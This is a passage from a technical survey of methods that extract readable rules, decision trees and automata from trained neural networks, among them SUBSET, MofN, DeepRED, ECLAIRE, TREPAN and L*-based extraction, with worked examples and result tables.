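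A distributed code can violate both assumptions. If a network starts from random weights, its hidden units have no names for training to preserve, and their activations may take any value in their range. In the rotated income layer, for example, two very different applicants gave unit 1 the same value, so no cut-off on that unit could tell them apart. Even when the units switch cleanly, extraction gives rules like "if 2 of {h₃, h₅, not h₈}, then h₁₁", which nobody can interpret without first working out what four hidden units stand for. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that randomly configured networks violate its assumptions.

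### Searching through subsets of links

If both assumptions hold, the simplest way to extract rules is to search each unit for combinations of inputs that are certain to turn it on. Towell and Shavlik call this the SUBSET method. It looks for groups of positive links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. For each group, it checks which negative links could pull the sum back below the threshold, and adds the condition that they do not.

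For unit Z, B and C together give 2, which is 0.5 more than the threshold. E could subtract 1, so the rule has to require that E is off. The same goes for B with D and for C with D. All three together give 3, and then E cannot keep the unit off. So SUBSET produces four rules:

- if B and C and not E, then Z
- if B and D and not E, then Z
- if C and D and not E, then Z
- if B and C and D, then Z

El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado point out in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) that a unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible subsets of its inputs. Four inputs have 16 subsets, and 20 have more than a million. Some early methods therefore limited the number of conditions in a rule. One of them allowed at most four conditions and still produced more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs. A limit also excludes rules that need many conditions. Towell and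 Shavlik calculated that for one of their problems, the lowest safe limit could still have required a search through more than 100,000 sets. Their own version instead limits the number of rules for each unit, so it may miss some of the combinations that turn the unit on.

### The six steps of MofN

The four rules for Z have a common structure. If "not E" is 1 when E is off and 0 when E is on, then −E equals (not E) − 1. The unit therefore turns on when B + C + D + (not E) exceeds 2.5, which gives a single rule:

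- if 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then Z

Towell and Shavlik noticed many such patterns in SUBSET's output and designed MofN to look for them directly. The method treats links with similar weights as interchangeable, so that only the number of active links matters. Four interchangeable links have 16 subsets but only five possible counts. The method has six steps:

1. **Cluster the weights.** Each link starts as its own group, and the method keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
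2. **Average.** Every link in a group gets the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate.** The method drops groups that can never affect whether the unit turns on. It also drops any group that makes no difference to the unit's state on any training example.
4. **Re-tune the biases.** The earlier steps may have changed when units turn on, so the method trains the constants again with the weights frozen. It also makes the activation function steeper, to bring the units closer to on or off.
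5. **Extract.** Each unit becomes one rule, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, the method replaces the weights and the threshold with plain M-of-N conditions.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* applies these steps to a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights are about 6 and four are about 1, so the first two steps produce a group of three heavy links at 6.1 and a group of four light links at 1.1. The light links add at most 4.4. With one heavy link on, the total is at most 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two heavy links alone total 12.2, which is above it. The light links therefore never change whether the total exceeds the threshold, and the method removes them. The resulting rule is "if 6.1 × (number true of A, C and F) > 10.9", which simplifies to "if 2 of {A, C, F}".

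A unit with two relevant groups may need several rules. Suppose it turns on when 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y and Z) exceeds 10. It then turns on if at least two of B, C, D and E are true, if one of them and at least two of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. If a unit would need more than five such rules, MofN keeps the weighted expression.

The clustering step can cause errors in networks with less orderly weights. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 and a threshold of 1.05. The links at 0.3 and 0.7 are not enough to turn the unit on together, but those at 0.3 and 0.8 are. MofN would average the weights to 0.35 and 0.75, so both pairs would add up to 1.1 and re-tuning the threshold could not separate them. KBANN networks are less prone to such errors because their weights start out either heavy or light, and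 training tends to keep them in loose clusters.

MofN is also much faster than SUBSET. According to Towell and Shavlik, its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links to each unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

### Tests on DNA

Both test problems come from molecular biology. The first is to recognise promoters, short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. Towell and Shavlik had 53 promoters, 53 other sequences and 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, an error rate of 50%. The second is to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that higher organisms remove when they make proteins. For this task they had 1,000 examples and 21 rules from textbooks, and the rules had an error rate of 39%.

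The table gives the number of extracted rules and how often they agreed with the network on the training examples. The last two columns separate the examples that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong.

| Problem and method | Rules | Fidelity (%) | Agreement where network is right (%) | Agreement where network is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 322 | 87 | 90 | 24 |
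| Promoters, MofN | fewer than 14 | 99 | 98 | 10 |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 364 | 86 | 87 | 38 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | fewer than 21 | 93 | 95 | 31 |

(The 99% must be slightly too high, since it exceeds both of the figures to its right.)

On new promoter examples, the MofN rules made significantly fewer errors than the SUBSET rules and than three methods that learn or revise rules without a network. The difference between the MofN rules and the network was not significant. On splice junctions, MofN did about as well as the network and two of the other methods, and SUBSET did much worse. A version of SUBSET's promoter rules short enough to print had an error rate of about 25%.

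The MofN rules for splice junctions made slightly fewer errors than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes low-weight links that had fit chance patterns in the training data. As evidence, they point out that MofN's rules for promoters once had the same advantage but lost it when a change in training reduced this overfitting.

The last column of the table is less encouraging for anyone who wants explanations, because the MofN rules disagreed with the network on about nine in ten of its training errors. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so the rules were right in those cases. This improves accuracy, but the rules do not explain why the network made those errors.

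When Towell and Shavlik trained a promoter network on all the examples, MofN extracted nine rules from it. One of them requires at least three of five nucleotides (DNA's four letters) to match in particular positions, whereas the original rules required every one to match. Five of the nine still contain numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". But the rules do show that the network had learned to ignore all the original rules about the twist of the DNA. A method that revises rules directly also dropped them, which suggests that the positions they mention matter less than biologists had supposed.

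The same paper tests KBANN on Monk's second problem, the puzzle that Perreault and colleagues' network failed to learn fully. The answer is "yes" if exactly two of six conditions are true, which an M-of-N rule can express in one line as "2 of the six and not 3 of the six". Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN 15 slightly wrong versions of the rule. Whenever MofN learned the puzzle, it recovered the correct rule exactly. Starting from rules makes a network easier to read, but a mistaken rule can keep it from learning. For seven of the 15 versions, the network could not even fit its training data, although an ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the puzzle from 47% of the cases.

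DNA problems may also suit MofN unusually well. A protein binds to a promoter if enough hydrogen bonds form between them, whichever bonds those are, and that is naturally an M-of-N condition. (Other researchers have looked for M-of-N rules in single layers of image networks.)

### DeepRED and the multiplication of rules

Most extraction methods in El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review of 89 papers are suited to networks with few layers. In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, extended an older method for one hidden layer, CRED, to networks of any depth. DeepRED runs the training examples through the network, records the activation of every unit, and then works backwards from each output:

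1. It fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer. The tree's branches become rules with conditions like "h₂ > 0.5".
2. For each different condition in these rules, it fits another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition is true.
3. It repeats this layer by layer until the conditions refer to the inputs.
4. It replaces the conditions in the output rules with the rules that explain them, one layer at a time. On the way, it deletes redundant conditions and rules that can never apply, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2.

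DeepRED needs neither of Towell and Shavlik's assumptions. The trees choose their own cut-offs and can use several for the same unit, so units do not have to be on or off. The final rules mention only inputs, so hidden units do not need names. But the trees are approximations fitted to the recorded examples, and the errors of one layer carry over into the next. (Proving that a rule holds for every input requires other methods, such as interval analysis.)

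The number of rules can grow very quickly. Suppose an output rule has three conditions, and each of them has four alternative explanations with two conditions each. The explanations can occur in any combination, so the rule turns into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with six conditions each. If the same happens in the next layer, each of the 64 turns into 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, for a total of 262,144. Deleting the impossible rules reduces the number, but often not enough.

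Distributed codes are likely to make this worse. A tree tests one unit at a time, while the next layer responds to a weighted sum of many. In the rotated income layer, the score is positive if −0.2 × unit 1 − 1.4 × unit 2 is above zero. A tree can only approximate that slanted boundary with a staircase of cut-offs, and every step adds conditions that the next tree has to account for.

Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks with various settings. About 46% of the runs failed because they used more than 10,000 megabytes of memory or took more than 24 hours. Most of the failed runs ran out of memory while merging rules. On a network that recognised handwritten 1s from 784 pixels, only four of 21 runs finished, all after inputs that mattered little were removed.

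DeepRED's most impressive result was on parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of eight inputs are on. A decision tree fitted to the network's answers never did better than chance on new cases. Using 150 of the 256 possible cases, DeepRED extracted a perfect set of 128 rules with eight conditions each, which is the shortest way to express parity in rules of this form.

A network with four inputs shows how this was possible. Suppose one hidden unit compares the first two inputs and another compares the last two. The cases 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 contain every combination of values for the first pair, for the last pair, and for the results of the two comparisons. So these four cases out of 16 are enough to describe each unit correctly, and combining the descriptions gives the right answer for the other 12.

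This depends on the network having such units. Zilke and colleagues had built the parity network by hand, with few connections and a clear role for each unit. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained fully connected networks of the same shape and could not repeat the result. The extracted rules were never right on more than half of the unseen cases. In these networks, most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where each set of rules depended on most of the inputs. The function and the number of units were the same, so the difference lies in how the network distributes the computation among its units.

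### Pruning a network before extraction

One remedy is to simplify the network before extracting rules. DeepRED's optional first step tests how well the network does without each input and removes the least important ones. In eight of 13 cases, extraction succeeded only with this step. Pruning inputs this way nearly always reduced the number of conditions, but removing too many lowered fidelity considerably on the handwritten digits.

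González and colleagues pruned the network's connections by removing one, retraining the network, and restoring the connection if accuracy fell by more than 1%. They tested this method on networks that had learned 20 true-or-false formulas perfectly, so that they could compare the extracted rules with the formulas.

One formula was "x₁, x₃ and x₅, or x₂ and none of x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅". In the original network, DeepRED needed five alternative conjunctions to describe a single hidden unit. After retraining, one unit stood for "x₁ and x₃" and another simply for x₅. The retraining in this example also pushed activations towards the ends of their range, from −1 to 1, by penalizing each unit by

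ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

where r is the average size of the unit's activation, ignoring its sign, and ρ is 0.99. A unit with an average of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.64, and one with an average of 0.95 gets only 0.02. In effect, this trains the network to satisfy Towell and Shavlik's on-off assumption.

Pruning and the penalty work best together. Pruning alone made the rules much shorter, but each remaining unit then handled more of the computation, and one cut-off was no longer enough to describe it. When González and colleagues allowed only a cut-off at zero for each hidden unit, the rules from pruned networks became very inaccurate. Adding the penalty made a single cut-off work about as well as several.

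Looking inside the network helped most when there were few examples. With a quarter of the possible cases as examples, the rules from pruned networks did better than an ordinary decision tree on unseen cases for 16 of the 20 formulas. Without pruning, DeepRED was not significantly better than the tree. No version did better than chance on parity, the problem that had motivated the work.

### ECLAIRE

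Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided DeepRED's multiplication of rules by connecting each hidden layer directly to the inputs. Their method, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

1. It labels every training example with the network's answer.
2. For each hidden layer separately, it fits a decision tree that predicts this answer from the layer's activations, and turns the tree into rules.
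3. For each rule, it notes which examples meet all the rule's conditions together. It then fits a tree that predicts this from the inputs. Every branch of the tree that ends in "true" becomes a rule for the original rule's answer.
4. It pools the rules from all the layers and lets them vote on each new case.

In the example above, DeepRED replaced one rule with 64 because it derived rules for each of the three conditions separately. ECLAIRE derives rules for the conjunction as a whole, so if that takes four branches, the result is four rules. ECLAIRE also never chains one layer's approximation to the next. With the tree-building program C5.0, its running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the number of units in the widest layer. Doubling the number of layers can therefore double the running time, and doubling the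 number of examples can multiply it by eight. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially with the depth.

The comparison covered six tasks. One was the exclusive-or of two inputs, with eight irrelevant inputs added. Two involved predicting subtypes of breast cancer from gene activity, two came from particle physics, and the last was letter recognition. The table compares ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a C5.0 tree fitted directly to the network's answers.

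| Task | DeepRED: fidelity (%) | DeepRED: rules | ECLAIRE: fidelity (%) | ECLAIRE: rules | Tree: fidelity (%) | Tree: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 88.1 | 9,150 | 91.4 | 87 | 53.0 | 1 |
| Tumour subtype, by staining | 92.3 | 4,141 | 94.7 | 48 | 93.0 | 22 |
| Tumour subtype, by tissue | 89.3 | 599 | 89.4 | 30 | 89.3 | 13 |
| MAGIC (physics) | 81.0 | 5,143 | 87.4 | 396 | 85.4 | 58 |
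| MiniBooNE (physics) | 86.4 | 263 | 94.6 | 1,485 | 94.1 | 151 |
| Letters | 4.1 | 16,203 | 55.7 | 1,219 | 60.3 | 468 |

ECLAIRE did at least as well as DeepRED on every task, usually with far fewer rules. On the exclusive-or, ECLAIRE took about four seconds and DeepRED took six and a half minutes. On MiniBooNE the difference was smaller, with ECLAIRE taking 49 minutes and DeepRED 66. DeepRED finished only because the researchers had kept its trees very small, which is also why it has so few rules there. ECLAIRE's results also varied less. On the exclusive-or, the standard deviation of the rule count was 16 for ECLAIRE and about 16,000 for DeepRED. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this difference to the multiplication, which magnifies small differences between trees.

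ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the simple tree. On the two tumour tasks and the two physics tasks, its fidelity was at most two points higher, and it needed between two and ten times as many rules. The tumour task based on tissue hardly tests extraction, because 91.3% of the patients belong to one class, so a single rule that always predicts that class would be more accurate than any of the extracted sets. ECLAIRE was better than the tree at ranking patients by risk on that task.

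The network classified 95% of letters correctly, but no rule set came close to reproducing its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think that ECLAIRE struggles with many classes because few examples meet the conditions of any one intermediate rule, which makes it hard to fit a tree. The settings may also have limited the trees' performance, since C5.0 scored only 63% when trained on the correct labels, far below the standard trees in Wei and Zhu's comparison on what seem to be the same data. ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 64.7% when it could also treat the inputs as a layer.

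So the exclusive-or is the only task where looking inside the network clearly helped. A tree builder looks for the single input that best separates the answers, but in an exclusive-or neither input is useful without the other. The network's hidden layers have already combined the two, so ECLAIRE's first trees can find useful splits there.

These networks were small even by 2021 standards. The largest had 248 hidden units, and ECLAIRE extracted almost 1,500 rules from it. Fitting the trees to half the training data roughly halved the number of rules and the running time, and lowered fidelity by at most half a point, but still left a long list for a person to read.

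### Keeping the intermediate rules

The multiplication happens only when a method removes the hidden units from its rules. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, January 2026) keeps them. It fits trees from each layer to the one before, much as DeepRED does, but keeps the rules for each layer as separate lines of a logic program, so the program's size grows only in proportion to the network's. (ASP is answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which "not" means that nothing in the program establishes the condition.)

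Their small example is a network with two hidden layers that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs. Call one unit in the first hidden layer p and one in the second q. The extracted program amounts to this:

- The output is 0 if q is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise.
- q is at most −0.37 if p is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
- p is at most 0.22 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 if both are 1.

Unit p's activation falls into three ranges rather than being simply on or off: it is 0.22 when both inputs are 0, 0.70 or 0.75 when they differ, and 0.92 when both are 1. A single cut-off on p alone cannot show whether the inputs match, so SUBSET and MofN would misdescribe this network. The tree describes it correctly by using two cut-offs.

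The main test used ECLAIRE's exclusive-or task, with 1,000 artificial examples and networks with one hidden layer. The best rules were 94% accurate, and the network they came from was 96.3%. On a harder version, where the answer depends on three inputs, the best rules reached 83.4% and their network 91.9%.

Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing these accuracies, which does not show how often the rules and the network give the same answer. In the main test, the rules were wrong on 6% of cases and the network on 3.7%. The two could therefore disagree on anywhere from 2.3% of cases, if the rules repeat all of the network's errors, to 9.7%, if they have no errors in common.

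The test shows that the method can recover a known formula while mostly ignoring eight irrelevant inputs. But the network had only one hidden layer, so the test gives little evidence about deeper networks, and it used no real data. It also casts some doubt on ECLAIRE's clearest success. An ordinary decision tree from another software package scored 84.4% on exclusive-or data generated the same way, where C5.0 had scored 52.6%, so part of ECLAIRE's large advantage may come from the choice of tree builder.

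Trieu and Son concede that the program for a larger network may be hard to read, and suggest analysing it instead. They counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules for the three-input task and found that a few units accounted for most of the appearances. A new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate, at 92.1%, and its rules scored 82.8%.

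## Extracting rules from the network's answers

SUBSET, MofN and DeepRED work poorly when a network's representations are distributed over many hidden units. One way to avoid this problem is to ignore the hidden units. A trained network gives an output for any input, so it can label any number of examples, and a learning program can fit a decision tree to those labels. Craven and Shavlik call a network used this way an oracle.

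A method that uses only the network's scores is unaffected by how the network arranges its concepts. The rotated income layer gives every applicant the same score as the readable one, so the method will extract the same tree from both. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) also applied the method to groups of 20 networks that make their predictions jointly. Craven argues that rules for individual hidden units multiply as a network gets larger, even if the function it computes is no more complicated. The drawback of ignoring the hidden units is that the tree doesn't show what any of them stands for.

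### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, works as follows:

1. It replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers.
2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf and gives every input the same answer.
3. It picks the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that end up at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf and the network agree.
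4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, it generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the leaf, and labels them with the network.
5. It chooses a test for the leaf, which may be an M-of-N condition, and splits the leaf in two.
6. It decides whether either of the new leaves is final, then returns to step 3. The process ends when every leaf is final or the tree reaches a size limit.

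Suppose TREPAN is building a tree for a loan network and has two leaves left to split. Leaf A receives 40% of applicants and agrees with the network on 95% of them. Leaf B receives 10% and agrees on 70%. The tree and the network therefore disagree on 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 of all applicants at A and 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 at B. Each share is the most that splitting the leaf could add to the tree's fidelity, so TREPAN splits B first, although there may be no good test for it. In Craven's experiments, growing the tree a whole level at a time gave nearly the same fidelity, so the main benefit of TREPAN's ordering is that the user can stop at any size.

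To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then tries adding a condition, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. Take the loan rule "approve if 2-of-{a, not b, c}", with all eight combinations equally common. Knowing a alone reduces the uncertainty about the answer by 0.19 bits. Adding "not b" and raising M gives 2-of-{a, not b}, which reduces it by 0.31 bits. Adding c without raising M gives the full rule, which removes the entire 1 bit of uncertainty.

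The search starts from a single condition, so it has the same weakness with exclusive-or as the plain tree in the ECLAIRE comparison. Collecting more answers from the network does not fix this.

Craven and Shavlik treated a leaf as final if they were 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs there. By the formula in Craven's thesis, this takes 52 inputs with the same answer and none with another, since 1.645² × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 51.4.

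### Results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks trained for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The trees could have at most 15 tests, and TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each one. They compared these trees with ones learned directly from the data by C4.5, a standard program of the time, and ID2-of-3, which uses M-of-N tests as TREPAN does. All figures are percentages on unseen examples.

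| Task | TREPAN: fidelity | TREPAN: accuracy | Network: accuracy | ID2-of-3: accuracy | C4.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on every task, and the difference was significant on every task except promoters. M-of-N tests can't fully explain this advantage, because ID2-of-3 uses them too. The size of the advantage depends somewhat on the settings. When Craven repeated the heart disease test with an improved TREPAN, its lead over C4.5 was about 9 points instead of 11.

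One can also calculate from the table how often the trees repeat the network's errors. With two possible answers, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. On heart disease, the network was wrong on 15.5% of patients, the tree on 18.2%, and they disagreed on 5.9%. Both were therefore wrong on (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9) / 2 = 13.9%, which is about nine in ten of the network's errors. By the same calculation, the promoter tree, though a decent classifier, repeats only four in ten of its network's errors. Craven attributes the low fidelity to the promoter networks giving significant weight to many of the 57 positions in the DNA, which a small tree cannot imitate.

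TREPAN's trees contain few tests. On protein coding, they needed 10 on average, while C4.5's needed 155. But the tests themselves can be hard to read. One of the protein-coding trees in Craven's thesis has only two, an 11-of-13 and a 14-of-28. A biologist would recognise some of the conditions in the first, such as the absence of TAG, TAA and TGA, the three triplets that end a protein. The second is equivalent to about 40 million conjunctions, and it is hard to see what anyone could learn from reading it.

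Craven also tried TREPAN on two networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules from them. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building, and the tree chose the same action as the network in 89–92% of situations, depending on the traffic. The other predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five tests got the direction right on 60.6% of days, against 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for C4.5. With only 216 test days, none of these differences was significant at the 5% level. The tree agreed with the network only about 80% of the time, yet simulated trading on its predictions earned about as much as trading on the network's. According to Craven, the tree matched the network's clear predictions and had trouble with those close to zero, where little money was at stake.

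### Why the network can be a better teacher than the data

As a tree gets deeper, the learner has fewer examples for choosing each test. The heart disease set has 303 patients, with about 270 available for training in each run. After four levels of even splits, C4.5 has to choose the next test using only about 17 patients at each leaf. TREPAN can always bring the number up to 1,000. The network may also have smoothed over some of the chance patterns in the patients' records, so that the tree doesn't fit them.

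Craven tested the first explanation by running TREPAN without generated inputs. On heart disease and promoters, fidelity then often fell as the trees grew. On the task of placing the stress in English words, fidelity was consistently lower. It hardly changed on protein coding, which had 15,000 training examples in each run. This mostly fits the explanation, although fidelity also changed little on voting, which has only 435 examples.

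Extracting rules is useful only if the network is better than a tree learned directly from the data, and Craven chose the tasks because the network was better on them. Even then, limiting the size of the extracted tree can cancel that advantage. On the word-stress task, TREPAN scored 83.9%, while an improved version of ID2-of-3, which used far larger trees, scored 85.3%.

### Inputs that never occur

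TREPAN's weak point is how it generates inputs. It draws each feature separately from that feature's values in the training data, so it ignores how features depend on each other.

Suppose half of all loan applicants have both a job and a salary, and the other half have neither. If TREPAN draws the two features separately, half of the applicants it generates have only one of the two. The network never saw such people in training, so its answers for them are more or less arbitrary. Suppose it approves only applicants with both. For real applicants, the single test "has a job" reproduces all its answers. But half of the generated applicants with a job have no salary, and the network rejects them. Since half of all generated applicants reach the leaf for "has a job" and the leaf is wrong about half of those, its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is very high. TREPAN therefore adds a test for salary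 that real applicants don't need. If the tree is limited to 15 tests, this leaves one fewer for distinctions that matter.

M-of-N tests distort the sample further. Craven gives an example in which x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, x₂ is true half of the time, and the path requires x₁ > 0.4 and then 1-of-{x₁ < 0.6, x₂}. TREPAN picks one of the two conditions in the set, in proportion to their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, and draws the other feature without requiring its condition to hold. Both conditions then hold for 40% of the generated inputs. Drawing x₁ and x₂ at random and keeping only the inputs that satisfy the path would give 25%.

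Craven's improved version partly corrects for dependence between features. It re-estimates the distributions from the training examples that reach a leaf, and uses the new estimates only if they differ significantly from those higher in the tree. In the loan example, every training applicant with a job has a salary, so the same is true of the applicants generated below the first test, and TREPAN no longer adds the useless test. It still has to choose the first test from a sample in which half the applicants are impossible. On the six tasks Craven tried, the new estimates made almost no difference to fidelity.

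The generated inputs most clearly hurt TREPAN on a task of diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where the features have many known dependencies. Its fidelity was 89.3%, and it rose to over 95% when Craven turned off the generated inputs. Ignoring the data and drawing every value with equal probability gave even worse results on this task and two others.

One remedy is to use unlabelled real inputs, such as the many DNA sequences that biologists have not yet characterised, since the network can supply the labels. Craven also suggests building known dependencies into the model that generates the inputs. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the training data. The features are independent within each cluster, but the positions of the clusters capture the dependence between them. If outgoings rise with income, for example, the clusters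 line up along a diagonal, and few generated applicants combine a high income with low outgoings. Independence within clusters also makes it easy to generate inputs that satisfy the thresholds on a path, because each threshold cuts off part of one feature's bell curve.

Unrealistic inputs waste tests if the tree is meant to describe the network's everyday behaviour, but some are needed if it is meant to show what the network would do with a strange input. Craven accepts that sampling inputs evenly is reasonable if the goal is equally high fidelity everywhere.

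### Surrogate trees today

A readable model fitted to another model's answers is now usually called a surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) counts TREPAN among the early examples and points out that one can replace the greedy search. Existing programs can find the best possible small tree for a set of labelled data, and they work equally well when the labels are a network's answers. Such a search would also solve exclusive-or, because it judges whole trees instead of one test at a time.

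Other recent work is about how to use a surrogate. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, turn a tree into linear constraints that people can query. Their example is a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the heat from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Most explanation tools need a complete case, such as a room at −10 and a heater that adds 20. REASONX can also take just the −10 and calculate that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110. It can also look for the smallest change that would lead to a different answer, and users can add their own constraints, such as that an applicant's age can't go down.

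State and colleagues make clear that all of this applies to a network only if the surrogate has high fidelity. Reading the smallest change that would alter a decision off a surrogate is particularly risky, because that change lies right at the tree's boundary, where a small error matters most. If the tree approves incomes above 0.50 and the network those above 0.53, the network will still reject an applicant who follows the tree's advice and reaches 0.51. Running the suggested case through the network first would catch this error and takes almost no effort.

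Some surrogates cover only the neighbourhood of one input, in the hope that the network is simpler there. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the fidelity of ordinary trees used in this way levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers. The paper blames the trees' straight cuts, each on a single feature, and reports that trees with gradual splits kept up better. So although the arrangement of the hidden code doesn't matter to these methods, the shape of the function still does. (A close match is also no guarantee of good predictions, as *Faithful to What?* (2025) found with a surrogate for medical insurance costs.)

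### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden activations after each, so its answer can depend on everything it has read so far. The usual readable model for such a network is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state designated as accepting. To accept sequences of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row, it needs four states: one for when it has not just read a 0, one for a single 0, one for two 0s in a row, and one for "000 has occurred", which it never leaves. Each entry in the table is a rule, such as "after two 0s in a row, if the next symbol is 0, reject the sequence".

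Early methods divided the space of hidden activations into regions and treated each region as a state. Even splitting each unit's range in half gives 2⁵⁰ regions for 50 units, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried this approach on their own networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete, and many had over 60,000 states.

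Their alternative uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. The first is whether the network accepts a particular sequence. The second is whether a proposed automaton matches the network, and if not, L* needs a sequence on which the two disagree. A network that has learned the "no 000" rule accepts the empty sequence, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes an automaton that accepts everything. The counterexample is 000. L* then compares the beginnings of sequences by adding the same ending to each. The network accepts 0 followed by 0 but rejects 00 followed by 0, so 0 and 00 must lead to different states. Further comparisons produce the four-state automaton.

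Running a sequence through the network answers the first kind of query. The second kind is harder because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, rough automaton built from regions of the hidden activations. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the network's answer shows which is wrong. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one of its regions. The method uses the hidden activations only to find sequences worth trying, and every counterexample it returns is genuine. However, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

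The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven simple languages that researchers often use as tests. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata, it recovered exactly the language on which Weiss and colleagues had trained the network. It also did well on sequences with balanced parentheses, where L* learned one more level of nesting from each new counterexample. The method reached eight levels in 400 seconds, whereas trying random sequences reached two or three.

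The method could expose a network's errors even when it failed to extract a usable automaton. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But it never produced a usable automaton for this network. A version with 134 states did little better than chance on the training examples, and the next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues say such cases, where the method finds errors that the test set missed, are "annoyingly frequent".

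### Kolen's objection

In 1994, when extraction still meant dividing the hidden activations into regions, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted states can be illusory. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and activations can be close together without meeting this condition.

One of Kolen's examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step and drops its whole-number part. An observer writes down A, B or C, depending on whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third. The sequences starting from 0.2 and 0.201 have the same first seven letters, ABCBABC, but the eighth is B for 0.2 and C for 0.201. Anyone who treats the three regions as states will conclude that the process is partly random, although each number completely determines the next. Smaller regions only postpone the problem. Kolen found the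 same behaviour in a network with three recurrent units. A thousand starting points within 0.01 of each other first gave different outputs at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range.

The other part of the objection is that a system's apparent complexity depends on how it is observed. Suppose an observer notes at regular intervals whether a white dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. The record consists of runs such as rrrlll or rrrrlll, in which the two lengths differ by at most one. No single finite automaton can describe the records from wheels of all speeds, because it would have to count without limit. A context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, a context-free grammar is not enough either. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent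 Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, conclude that neither the number of states nor the kind of grammar is an objective property of the system.

L* avoids much of the first problem. It puts two beginnings in the same state only if no ending it has tried separates them, which is about as close to Kolen's definition as a finite number of queries can get. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter rule for hidden states, merging two only when every possible next symbol takes them to the same activations. The second problem is also less serious when the task itself fixes the outputs, as "accept" and "reject" do for email addresses. Kolen sees little harm in extraction anyway if the automaton is the goal and one discards the network afterwards.

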